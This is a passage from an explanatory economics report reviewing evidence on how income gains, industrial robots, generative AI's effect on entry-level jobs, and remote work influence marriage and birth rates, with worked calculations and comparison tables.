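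Shourian's estimates for the United States between 1980 and 2010 are much larger. Because having children itself lowers women's pay, Shourian predicted wages from the jobs men and women held before 1970 and national pay growth in those jobs. A 10-percentage-point rise in women's predicted wages relative to men's lowered the share of women who were mothers by 4 points, reduced the average number of children by about 0.7, and delayed first births by more than three years. The effect on fertility was strongly negative among married women, but single women had more children when their relative wages rose.

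An effect that large is hard to reconcile with national trends. Women's wages rose from less than 50 percent of men's to more than 65 percent over the period, which by this estimate would have reduced the average family by about one child. But Shourian also notes that American fertility stabilized after 1980. Other changes, such as cheaper childcare, may have offset some of the fall, but they are unlikely to have canceled an effect of this size almost exactly. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Shourian cites work by Cai and Winters, who found that higher pay reduces births among female college graduates only modestly.

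Studies of trade are consistent with the findings from the coal and fracking booms. Shourian cites research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, which found that marriage and births fell where competition from foreign factories reduced men's earnings relative to women's. The effects were smaller and went the other way where competition hit industries that employed mostly women. These results suggest that births would fall if automation took men's jobs and spared women's.

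### Rising house prices

A rise in house prices makes owners richer without changing their wages, so economists have used it as another test of the income effect. Bulman and colleagues list several such studies, most comparing owners with renters, and report that owners had more babies soon after prices rose. The studies did not follow families long enough to show whether the owners ended up with more children or just had them sooner.

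For couples who rent and hope to buy, a rise in house prices only adds to their costs. Black and colleagues found that college-educated women in expensive American cities had about 0.2 fewer children than similar women in cheap cities whose husbands had similar incomes. Housing costs may not explain the whole gap, because some couples who want large families move to cheaper places. If AI profits push up share and house prices, older owners will gain most of the wealth, and young renters will have to pay more for an extra bedroom.

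### How large an AI dividend would have to be

One way to compare these estimates is to ask how much births change when income rises by 10 percent. This requires converting lottery prizes into yearly income. Cesarini and colleagues spread each prize over 20 years at 2 percent interest, so a million kronor becomes about 60,000 kronor a year, about a third of the median Swedish adult's disposable income in 2010. The fracking figure counts men's extra jobs as well as their higher pay, a combined gain of about 9 percent for every $1,000 of production per resident.

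The last column shows how much income would have to rise to increase the TFR by 75 percent, from 1.2 to 2.1, if births kept rising linearly with income.

| Evidence | More births for 10% more income | Rise in income needed for a TFR of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery, over ten years | 2.5% | 300% |
| Average of three lottery studies, over five years | 1.9% | 400% |
| Coal boom, completed families, earnings elasticity of 0.5 | 5% | 150% |
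| Coal boom, completed families, cumulative gain in earnings | 1.5% | 500% |
| Fracking boom, births soon after the boom | 6% | 125% |

On the Swedish estimate, the dividend would need to be about 530,000 kronor a year for 20 years, or $73,000 in 2010 dollars. If both partners received one, a government would have to pay each young adult about half of that, which is still one and a half times what the median Swedish adult took home. The simple household formula, in which births rise in proportion to income, would require a dividend of only three-quarters of a couple's full-time pay. It therefore overstates the response to money by a factor of about two.

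Alaska has paid a small version of such a dividend since 1982. Nearly every resident receives a yearly share of the earnings from the state's oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. By the Swedish estimate, payments of that size to both parents would raise births by 2 or 3 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes in a state with fewer than 800,000 people. Children also receive the dividend, so a baby can bring a family more than $20,000 by age 18. The payment is therefore partly a baby bonus, and any effect on births can't be attributed to income alone.

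Basic-income trials can also be too small to detect an effect on births. Suppose a trial pays 1,000 young adults $1,000 a month for three years. Those payments, $36,000 per person, would lead to about 8 extra births in the group within five years on the Swedish estimate and almost none on the American one. About 210 births would happen anyway, and chance could easily move that number by 14 in either direction. A trial that found no effect on births would therefore be weak evidence against the lottery results. Bulman and colleagues conclude from their own data that unconditional government transfers are unlikely to raise fertility much.

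Unlike a general dividend, a baby bonus goes only to people who have a child, so it lowers the cost of having one as well as adding to the family's income. In the household formula, a bonus achieves the same number of births as a dividend for about half the money. The required bonus is still very large, at about 13 percent of a couple's full-time earnings over the years in which they might raise children. Over 20 years, that is more than two and a half years' pay for both partners, for each child.

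*Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil 2024) reports that the number of countries trying to raise their birth rate grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, and that they have generally had little success. Most of these governments offered far less than two and a half years' pay for each child, so their results do not show what a payment that large would do.

### Why the estimates may not hold at that scale

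The table assumes for simplicity that births rise in proportion to the dividend. The typical prize behind the Swedish estimate is worth a fraction of that dividend, and Cesarini and colleagues' data include too few large prizes to show whether the last million kronor adds as many births as the first. In the American data, even prizes above $1 million, many times the cost of raising a child, led to only a modest rise in births. People who already have as many children as they want may spend additional money on those children or on other things.

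A lottery win also makes the winner richer relative to other people, which a national dividend can't do for everyone. Cesarini and colleagues point out that money may help a man marry because it makes him more attractive than other men. If that explains the extra marriages, giving every man the same amount would produce none of them. They therefore treat their estimate as a likely upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth. A national dividend could also push up rents. Black and colleagues argue that in cities where land is scarce, higher incomes raise the price of housing, which cancels part of the gain in births.

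The historical record is the strongest reason to doubt that higher incomes from AI would raise births. Incomes in rich countries have risen greatly over the past two centuries while births have fallen. Weil attributes the fall partly to lower child mortality and partly to changes that came with economic growth, such as higher returns to schooling, better opportunities for women, pensions that replaced support from children, and cheaper contraception. In the 2000s some demographers thought that births were recovering in the most developed countries. Weil repeated their comparison with 2019 data and found that fertility stops falling at very high levels of development but does not rise. An AI boom would probably bring more of the changes that come with growth, and they could easily outweigh an income effect as small as the one in the lottery studies.

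The lottery studies also leave out lower wages, which might be the largest change. Most winners kept their jobs and cut their hours only a little, so they would still have lost as much pay for each hour taken off to raise a child. If an AI dividend came with lower wages, parents would lose less pay by taking that time off, and births might rise by more than the lottery figures imply. But Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of income changes, many of which used layoffs, and most of them found that men who lost income had fewer children. Layoffs also bring stress and a loss of status, which a monthly payment may not repair.

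## What industrial robots did to marriage and births

Factories have used industrial robots in large numbers since the early 1990s, long enough for researchers to study the effects on the families of the workers affected. Most studies compare regions or industries within a country, because comparing whole countries is a poor way to measure these effects. South Korea, for example, is among the countries with the most robots per factory worker and has one of the lowest birth rates, but it differs from other countries in many other ways, and a shortage of young workers may itself lead firms to buy robots.

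### Estimating how many robots a region has

The International Federation of Robotics, an organization of robot suppliers, counts robots by country and industry but not by town or region. Researchers estimate the regional numbers from the mix of local industries:

exposure of a region = sum over industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

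Suppose a country's car factories have 20 robots per 1,000 workers, its food factories have 2, and other employers have none. A region with 25 percent of its workers in car factories and 10 percent in food factories has an exposure of 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 robots per 1,000 workers. A region with 1 percent in car factories and 10 percent in food factories has an exposure of 0.4. The calculation assumes that every car factory has the national average of robots per worker, which is wrong for any single factory but tolerable across hundreds of regions. Most researchers use the mix of industries from before the robots arrived, because today's mix may already reflect jobs lost to robots.

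American firms buy more robots in good years, when people also earn more and are more likely to marry, so a simple comparison would make robots look better for families than they are. Economists deal with this by using robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, meaning a variable that predicts American robot adoption but has no other connection with American families. When welding robots become cheaper or better, carmakers in both Germany and Michigan buy them, but German purchases do not depend on marriage rates in Michigan. Economists first predict each region's exposure to robots from adoption abroad, then compare births across regions using only this predicted exposure.

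The method fails if something else affects the same industries in several countries at once. Competition from Chinese factories is the obvious candidate, and the better studies check that their results hold after accounting for it.

### American regions and the marriageable-men argument

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, applied this method to 741 local labor markets in the United States from 2005 to 2016, with robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. They were testing the sociologist William Julius Wilson's argument from the 1980s that as well-paid factory jobs disappeared, fewer men earned enough to be attractive as husbands, so fewer women married. Gary Becker's theory of marriage leads to a similar prediction, but it depends on men's pay relative to women's rather than on men's pay alone. In his theory, couples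 gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialize in paid work and the other in the home, and that gain shrinks as women's pay approaches men's.

Anelli and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure, or 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, lowered men's income by 5.8 percent and women's by 1.6 percent, though the drop for women could be due to chance. This narrowed the income gap between men and women by 4.2 percent. More women joined the workforce, while men's participation hardly changed. The share of people who were divorced rose by 9 percent, and the share living with an unmarried partner rose by 10 percent. Marriage fell by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from no change, but the fall was larger and clearer among people aged 30 to 50.

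Exposure to robots shifted births from married to unmarried mothers. In an average year, 33 of every 1,000 women aged 16 to 50 had a baby while married and 19 had one while unmarried. One standard deviation more exposure lowered the first rate by about 4, or 12 percent, and raised the second by about 3, or 15 percent. Most of the extra births were to women who were not living with a partner. The estimated effect on total births was zero, with a margin of error of about 7 percent in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest fall or rise.

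The average region experienced a smaller change. The United States went from 1.3 to 2.4 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, an increase of a little over half a standard deviation. If the effects are proportional, robots lowered births to married women by about 7 percent in a typical region and raised births to unmarried women by about 9 percent.

The results hold when Anelli and colleagues account for Chinese competition, leave out the electronics industry (which contributes most to the estimates), or restrict the sample to people who had not moved in the past year. Between 1980 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, births to married women were not falling faster in the regions that later became more exposed to robots.

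The evidence on final family size is weaker. Among women aged 45 and over, greater exposure to robots was associated with 3.7 percent fewer children for married women and 21 percent more for unmarried women. But the survey recorded only women's marital status when they were surveyed, and robots also raised divorce. A woman who had two children while married and later divorced counts as an unmarried mother of two, so divorce, rather than additional births, may explain part of the 21 percent increase.

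Robots lowered men's pay both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so the American data can't distinguish Wilson's argument from Becker's. The fracking boom raised births and men's pay but not marriage rates, which is evidence against the simplest version of Wilson's argument.

### Weak and uneven effects in Europe

*Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) used much the same method for regions of Germany, France, Italy and the UK from 1997 to 2017, and of Czechia and Poland from 2007 to 2017. It found little effect overall. Total fertility fell significantly only in Italy, by 0.0012 children per woman for each extra robot per 10,000 workers, and that result only just passed a lenient statistical test. A rise in robots the size of the American standard deviation would lower Italian total fertility by about 0.02 children per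 woman.

Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz estimated 35 effects of robots on fertility, covering the total fertility rate and the rates for six age groups in each of the four countries and in Czechia and Poland combined. Six were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Two of the six were positive, for women in their late thirties in Czechia and Poland and in their early forties in the UK. The researchers suggest that robots replaced fewer workers in Czechia and Poland because labor was cheap there.

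The clearest pattern is in Germany, where robots lowered births in regions with few graduates, and the effect weakened as the share of graduates rose. On the published figures, it would disappear where about a third of people were graduates. Births also fell more in German regions that had relied heavily on manufacturing. In France, however, robots were associated with more births in the less educated regions. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz think that generous family benefits and a strong norm of having two children may make French couples less sensitive to job risks.

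The European results do not support the marriageable-men argument very well. If robots reduced births by making men worse prospects as husbands, births should have fallen most where men held most of the factory jobs. That happened in the UK, and there were weaker signs of it in Czechia and Poland. But in Germany, France and Italy, births fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz suggest that women may have left the factories sooner than men and ended up in insecure service jobs, which made it harder to start a family.

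Claudio Costanzo's *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, which treats a birth as an irreversible investment, covers 59 regions in seven European countries between 2000 and 2021. On average, robots had no effect on women's age at first birth, but the effect varied with the education of women in the region. Compared with other regions, one more robot per 1,000 workers brought first births forward by 0.32 years in regions with an above-average share of women with little education, and by 0.23 years in regions with many highly educated women. It delayed them by 0.23 years in regions with many women of medium education.

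This fits the common finding that automation replaces routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale while work at the top and bottom grows. The delay is less certain than the two advances because the figures measure differences between regions. In the simpler of Costanzo's two estimates, one more robot per 1,000 workers brought first births forward by 0.19 years in regions without many medium-educated women. In regions with many of them, it delayed first births by only 0.04 years on net, or about two weeks, so the difference was mostly that births there did not move earlier as they did elsewhere.

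Costanzo also simulated two possible reasons for the changes in timing. Making career costs 20 percent more uncertain shifted the age at first birth by less than 0.01 years. A lasting 5 percent change in job opportunities delayed births by about 0.2 years in a population with mostly medium education and brought them forward by about 0.3 years in a highly educated one. If the model is right, expected careers affect the timing of births much more than general uncertainty does. The same 5 percent change raised the share of people who stayed childless by about 0.8 percent in the first population and lowered it by about as much in the second.

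### Individual records from Sweden

Researchers need records of individuals to learn which people change their behavior. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) links government registers of jobs, education, marriages and births for the whole Swedish population. It follows people aged 18 to 45 from 1994 to 2017, and its analysis of first births alone covers about 3.0 million women and 3.2 million men.

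A person's exposure to robots was based on the industry they worked in. Each industry's exposure was its increase in robots since 1993, minus the increase that output growth alone would have required, divided by its number of workers in 1993. For example, an industry that had 10,000 workers and 50 robots in 1993 and has 250 robots now has gained 200 robots. If its output grew by 40 percent, it would have needed 20 more robots for that growth. The remaining 180 give an exposure of 18 robots per 1,000 workers.

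Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy then estimated how a rise of one standard deviation in exposure changed the rate at which people had a first, second or third child, married or divorced. Among employed people, the average effects were close to zero. The largest was a 4 percent lower rate of becoming a father. The effects differed by level of education.

| Change in the rate for one standard deviation more exposure | First birth | Second birth | Third birth | First marriage | Divorce |
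|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, basic education | +1% | −1% | −2% | +2% | +5% |
| Women, medium education | −3% | +2% | −5% | +1% | +3% |
| Women, degree | +3% | +5% | +1% | +3% | −14% |
| Men, basic education | −6% | −1% | +2% | −2% | +6% |
| Men, medium education | −1% | +1% | −2% | 0% | −5% |
| Men, degree | +5% | +3% | −3% | +3% | −12% |

Basic education here includes people who finished upper secondary school, and medium education means shorter courses after that. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy conclude that robots lowered births and weakened marriages among people with basic and medium education, and had the opposite effect or none among graduates. The table mostly supports this, but the pattern is much clearer for men than for women. Women with basic education had first children at almost the same rate whatever their exposure to robots. Contrary to the pattern, men with medium education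 were less likely to divorce in more robotized industries.

The effects were larger for people who had left a robotized industry and were out of work. One standard deviation more exposure in their last industry lowered the rate of first births by 10 percent among women and 9 percent among men, and the rate of third births by 11 percent among women. Marriage fell by 6 percent and divorce rose by 5 percent among men, but neither changed much among women. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy did not divide this group by education, because few graduates left a robotized industry and stayed out of work.

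With robot adoption in Finland as the instrument, the estimated fall in first births among people out of work is larger, at 12 percent for women and 17 percent for men, and the fall in men's marriages grows to 13 percent. These estimates are much less precise. The 17 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the 12 percent for women could be due to chance. The most solid results by education are for divorce, which rose by 8 percent among both women and men with basic education and fell by 17 percent among women and 18 percent among men with degrees. Most of the estimated changes in first births by education are smaller than their margins of error.

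The Swedish TFR fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.71 just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and to 1.43 by 2024. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy think robots explain very little of this. The effects are small, they apply mainly to people in manufacturing, and the gains of graduates partly offset the losses of other workers. A rough calculation supports this view. If a fifth of young men worked in industries with robots, and exposure rose by a full standard deviation for all of them after 2010, first births would fall by about 1 percent, whereas the TFR fell by 14 percent before the pandemic. The timing also fits poorly, because robots had been spreading in Sweden since the early 1990s, long before this decline began.

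Robots can still widen the gap between educational groups. Men with degrees became fathers at a rate about 48 percent higher than men of the same age with basic education, and one standard deviation more exposure to robots widens that difference by about 12 percent, according to the table. In many countries, graduates once had fewer children than other people, and Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy see robots as one of the forces now reversing that pattern.

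The registers don't identify unmarried couples before 2011, and living together without marrying is very common in Sweden, so robots may have discouraged marriage without reducing the number of couples living together. The study also could not account for whether a person's partner worked in a robotized industry, so it may understate the effect on couples in which both partners did.

Sweden has strong unions, generous unemployment benefits and strict rules on dismissal. Workers there who lose a job to a robot usually find another, though often a worse one. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy expect larger effects in countries where losing a job has worse consequences for workers.

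### China

*工业机器人应用如何影响年轻人婚育行为?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses Chinese census data for 2005, 2010 and 2015 to study how robots affect young people's marriages and births. It compares counties with different exposure to robots, using robot adoption in Germany as the instrument. Where robots spread more, people aged 20 to 40 married slightly later and divorced more often, and women had fewer children.

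Xu and colleagues report that doubling a county's exposure to industrial robots delayed first marriage by about 11 days, added 8 divorced people per 1,000 and reduced the number of children by 19 per 1,000 women. These figures are a little too high for a doubling because the equation uses the natural logarithm of exposure, so the estimates apply to a 2.7-fold rise. A doubling would delay first marriage by about 7 days, add 6 divorced people per 1,000 and reduce the number of children by 14 per 1,000 women, a 1 percent fall from the average of 1,413. Even a tenfold rise in exposure would lower the number by only about 3 percent. The one-child policy was still in force for most of this period, which may have limited how far births could respond.

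Unlike the other studies, this one measures exposure with each year's mix of local jobs. Xu and colleagues argue that Chinese industry changed too fast for an older mix to be a good guide. With this method, part of the rise in exposure comes from workers moving into factories, which could affect marriage and births for reasons unrelated to robots. The results stayed much the same when they controlled for the mix of jobs.

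Their evidence on wages helps separate the two versions of the marriageable-men argument. In a 2016 household survey, women earned more in counties with more robots, and men's earnings were no lower. If robots reduced births without making men poorer, women's improved position relative to men must matter, as Becker's theory predicts. In the same survey, parents in counties with more robots spent more on each child's schooling. Some models predict this response, which makes children more expensive.

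Other research on China reached a different conclusion about men's earnings. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households and found that one standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered employment by 7 percent and hourly earnings by 8 percent, with larger effects among men and less educated workers. Their estimate is probably more reliable because they observed the same people repeatedly, and it brings the results for China closer to those for the United States. Women's position relative to men improved either way. Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024), in *Robots, gender economic opportunities and household adjustment*, also found that the gaps between men and women in employment, income and working hours narrowed more in regions that introduced robots.

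*Crisis or New Norm?*, a paper presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, compares robot numbers in Chinese provinces with survey answers that 53,230 people gave between 2006 and 2018. People in provinces with more robots married later and less often, were more likely to live together unmarried or divorce, and wanted fewer children. They also held more permissive views on sex and felt less obliged to marry or to support their parents. Provinces are large and differ in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than the county study's. But if robots change attitudes as well as incomes, paying displaced workers would not undo the whole effect.

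### From factory robots to AI

According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), no credible study can yet estimate the social effects of general-purpose AI robots, because most existing evidence is about industrial robots. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy nevertheless expect generative AI to delay marriage and births substantially further. They argue that AI will make robots cheaper and more capable, which would bring them into workplaces outside manufacturing. They also cite early evidence that generative AI is reducing job openings for young graduates.

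The link between work and first births probably also holds for jobs lost to AI. In the Swedish registers, women with a job had a first child at 1.76 times the rate of women without one, and men with a job at twice the rate of men without one. At least in Sweden, most women seem to want a job before they have a child, whereas the simple household formula predicts that a woman who loses her wage but keeps other income will have more children, because she gives up less pay to care for them. If AI kept 5 percent of young women out of work for years, and if having a job accounted for the whole difference in first births between women with and without one, first births would fall by about 2 percent. The true effect would probably be smaller, since some women without jobs are ill or have other reasons to wait.

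Graduates may not benefit from generative AI as they did from robots. Robots took over other people's tasks and increased the demand for engineers, programmers and managers, which is probably why graduates in robotized industries married and had children at slightly higher rates. Generative AI can do much of those graduates' work. It could make graduates less secure, narrowing the gap between educational groups that robots widened, or it could leave experienced graduates better off while recent ones struggle to find a first job. The effect on recent graduates matters more for births, since people usually have a first child some years after starting work.

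The small total effect of robots is a poor guide to the effect of AI, because few people worked alongside robots. In the United States, the number of robots rose by about one per 1,000 workers in eleven years, whereas office software can reach most desk workers in a country within a year or two. If AI displaced workers in many industries at once, fewer people could gain, and the offsetting effects that kept total births stable in Europe and the United States might not appear.

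AI could widen the pay gap between men and women, which factory robots narrowed. Robots mostly replaced men, whereas AI can do clerical work, which employs many women. If women's pay fell relative to men's, Becker's theory would predict more marriages and fewer divorces, but the Swedish evidence suggests that women who lost their jobs would delay having children. Births would probably fall in countries where couples depend on two incomes.

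## Generative AI, early careers, remote work and housework

In Sweden, people with a job become parents at almost twice the rate of people without one, so generative AI could lower births by keeping young people out of work. It could also change how easily parents combine a job with a baby, and how many hours of chores and childcare they have to do.

Hardly any research directly studies the link between exposure to generative AI and births. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology popular, came out in November 2022, and someone who graduated at 22 that year is now only 26. Economists therefore have to combine recent evidence on AI and jobs with older evidence on jobs and births, and any conclusion is subject to the weaknesses of both.

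### Fewer openings for beginners

The most detailed evidence on AI and young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and track employment in each group by age.

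Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew even in the most exposed group. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had, and base pay has hardly changed.

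The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the missing jobs amount to about 12 percent of the jobs that age group held. If everyone who missed out had stayed unemployed, and the Swedish difference in first births applied, first births at those ages would be about 5 percent lower. But growth in other occupations made up for most of the loss, leaving the age group's total employment only 2 percent below its 2022 level. A 2 percent fall in employment would lower first births by about 1 percent, though some of those who missed out are presumably in worse jobs than they had hoped for.

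Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. One reason to think it played a part is that the losses depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, and showed no clear relationship with the amount of joint work.

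Several other findings weaken the case. Exposed occupations grew rapidly early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. By November 2022, however, they had only returned to their old position, and they have since fallen well below it. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 percentage points to 9. By 2024, the gap was only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's large national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration.

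*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms rather than occupations, using résumés covering 65 million American workers. It counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at these firms fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Caixin's commentary *How AI Is Squeezing Young People's Family Plans* (2025) puts the relative fall at 7.7 percent after six quarters and adds that juniors who already had jobs were promoted more often. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, which could bias the comparison.

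A Danish study described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether a worker's firm encouraged AI use. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no jump in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. Openings in exposed jobs can fall without raising unemployment if graduates take other work. AI probably explains some of the drop in entry-level office hiring, but the evidence can't yet show how much.

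There are signs of a similar change in China. Zhaopin, a large recruitment website, told Caixin that openings in editing, customer service and visual-interaction work had shrunk since ChatGPT came out, while AI-related hiring had surged (*AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows*, 2026).

### Young women and young men

Young women hold more of the exposed jobs than young men. The table uses ADP figures, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, for employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds and for men's and women's shares of exposed jobs.

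| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the most exposed fifth of occupations | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share working in the next most exposed fifth | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Yearly employment growth since late 2022, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Yearly employment growth since late 2022, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% |

Women's employment grew more slowly than men's even in jobs with little exposure to AI, and the researchers do not yet know why. The difference in employment growth between the least and most exposed jobs is similar for both sexes, at 5.8 points a year for women and 5.2 for men. The greater harm to young women from AI exposure therefore comes mainly from more of them working in exposed occupations, not from different treatment by firms that use AI.

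In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, Adserà gives a reason this could change. An International Monetary Fund report found that women are more likely than men to hold jobs that AI could affect, but that in many of those jobs, such as teaching and care, AI would help the worker rather than replace her. Women would then gain or lose relative to men depending on which kind of job they hold, and Adserà expects the effects on marriage and births to differ by education.

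### Whether a weaker career makes children cheaper

Fewer job openings and slower promotion could raise or lower births. People lose less by interrupting a career that is worth less, but young people who are unsure of their income may wait to have children until they feel secure.

Suppose a woman starts work at 25 on $40,000, gets a $3,000 raise every year for ten years, and then earns $70,000 a year until she retires at 65. If a year at home with a baby delays every later raise by a year, she loses $70,000 over her career. That is more than a year of her pay at the time, because she reaches each later step a year late but retires at the same age.

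Now suppose AI takes over the work that used to earn promotions, and her raises are only half as large. Her pay stops rising at $55,000, so the year at home costs her $55,000, which is 21 percent less. Her lifetime earnings fall by 20 percent, from $2.64 million to $2.12 million. If she lives on her own pay, the cheaper time off nearly offsets the lower income, but food, clothes and other costs that don't depend on her wage become harder to afford, so she would probably have slightly fewer children. If she has a partner whose pay is unaffected, the couple's income falls by much less than 20 percent, and the cheaper time off could lead them to have more children.

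A woman who can't find a first job has good reasons to delay having a baby, although the same argument implies that she should have one now. She doesn't know what she will earn, and she may not have a home of her own. In countries such as Sweden and Germany, parental benefit depends on earlier pay, so she would also receive much less than if she had worked for a year or two first.

The evidence suggests that people wait to have children when work is insecure. Adserà reviews research showing that unemployment and unstable contracts reduce births. Where factory jobs disappeared in the past, a rise in teenage births sometimes offset part of the fall, but Adserà thinks this is unlikely to happen again because teenage births are now much rarer. Clerical work employs many women with a medium level of education, and its jobs and pay had already shrunk before generative AI, making it harder for those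 women to combine steady work with a family.

Young people who can't find work may also stay in education. Caixin's commentary on family plans argues that AI will delay first jobs and lengthen studies in China, lowering a fertility rate already about half the replacement level. It cites Fudan University in Shanghai, which planned to admit 4,000 undergraduates and 12,000 postgraduates in 2025. Those numbers reflect government plans and a weak job market as much as AI, but a student who finishes a master's degree at 26 is likely to have a first child later than one who starts work at 22.

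### Jobs that demand constant learning

People who do find work may have to keep learning for longer as AI changes what employers need. *Childbearing in the Knowledge-Based Society* (Luo, Jarosz and Matysiak, 2025) studied how jobs that require continued learning affect the timing of a first child. The study followed 3,488 women and 3,267 men in Germany, born between 1965 and 1984, from age 17 until their first child or age 45. It sorted occupations into four groups by how much they require workers to keep up to date and apply new knowledge.

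By their late twenties, 46 percent of women who had started in the least demanding jobs were mothers, compared with 33 percent of those who had started in the most demanding jobs. The gap had almost closed by 45, when 23.7 percent of the women from the least demanding jobs and 26.5 percent of those from the most demanding were still childless. Men in demanding jobs also became fathers later, but fewer of them stayed childless. Among men who had started in the more demanding half of jobs, 31 percent had no children by 45, compared with about 36 percent in the other half.

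These percentages come from a statistical model that holds education, income and type of occupation constant. Even so, people who choose jobs with constant training might have waited to have children anyway. The researchers also counted only first births, and a woman who has her first child at 34 has less time for a second.

If AI pushes more jobs into the demanding group, the German results suggest that women would have their first child later, with only slightly more remaining childless. But the women in the study could wait until they were established in their careers before taking a break. If skills go out of date every two or three years, a break at 35 may harm a woman's career as much as one at 28. Better fertility treatment could make a long delay less risky. Adserà notes that clinics already use AI to select embryos and adjust hormone treatment, which may raise success rates, though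 many people can't afford the treatment.

### Women's wages in Chinese cities

Evidence from China links AI to higher pay for women. In *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) counted job advertisements for AI-related work in each city and matched them with a household survey from 2016 to 2022. In a year when a city had 1,000 more of these advertisements, women's wages were 0.46 percent higher, with no difference for men. The gains went mostly to women in clerical, service and production jobs, where the researchers think AI helped with customer contact and coordination rather than replacing those tasks.

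One standard deviation across cities, about 12,400 advertisements, corresponds to 5.7 percent higher pay for women. In the household formula, when a couple has equal pay and the mother does the childcare, a 5.7 percent rise in her wage alone lowers the number of children by about 1 percent. Studies of factory robots in China also found that women gained relative to men and that births fell slightly.

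Fang and colleagues describe their result as an association because a booming technology industry attracts AI jobs to a city and raises pay there for many other reasons. The survey ends in 2022, so it covers the years of image recognition and recommendation software and offers little evidence about chatbots that can write a letter or answer a customer. The work for which Zhaopin reported fewer openings after ChatGPT's release included customer service, where women had gained.

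### Working from home and births

Some jobs let a parent take a child to the doctor in the morning and finish a report in the evening. Working from home became common during the Covid-19 pandemic and has remained so in many countries. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (*Work from Home and Fertility*, 2026) surveyed people in 38 countries from November 2024 to February 2025 and analyzed the answers of 11,314 people aged 20 to 45. They added up each person's existing children, any on the way, and any planned.

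When both partners worked from home at least one day a week, the total number of children born and planned was 0.32 per woman (14 percent) higher than when neither did, after accounting for age, education, marriage, employment and country. Much of this total consists of plans, though, and many people have fewer children than they planned.

There is also a selection problem, because parents, and people who want to become parents soon, look for jobs that allow them to work from home. If that explained the whole gap, letting more people work from home would bring no extra births. But some people may have a child only because they know they could move to a flexible job afterwards, in which case selection is part of how remote work raises births. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

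In a later version of the paper, *Work from Home and Fertility* (2026), Davis, Aksoy and colleagues also asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in their own work would affect how many children they planned to have. Women who imagined gaining the option to work from home planned 0.15 more children on average, and those who imagined losing it planned 0.10 fewer. The gap between American couples who both work from home and those who both don't is 0.47 children, so the 0.15 increase accounts for about a third of it. Partners' jobs and selection could explain the rest.

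They also used census data to compare women by occupation and state before and after the pandemic. Where the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose by 10 percentage points, the chance that a woman had a baby in a given year rose by 4.5 percent. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because women who chose their occupations before the pandemic could not have known which ones would become remote. But those occupations may have changed in other ways, for instance by keeping their staff while shops and restaurants closed. Yearly births also can't show whether women had more children or only had them sooner, as mostly happened after lottery wins in the United States.

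If the relationship is causal, the lasting rise in remote work added 68,000 American births in 2024, or about 2 percent. Aksoy and colleagues estimate that birth rates in Japan and South Korea would be 4 to 5 percent higher if people there worked from home as much as people in Canada, the UK and the US. In South Korea, where the total fertility rate is about 0.8, that increase is less than 0.04 children per woman. But remote work costs governments almost nothing. Judging by the lottery studies, incomes would have to rise by about a fifth to increase births by a similar amount.

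### Whether AI will spread remote work or shrink it

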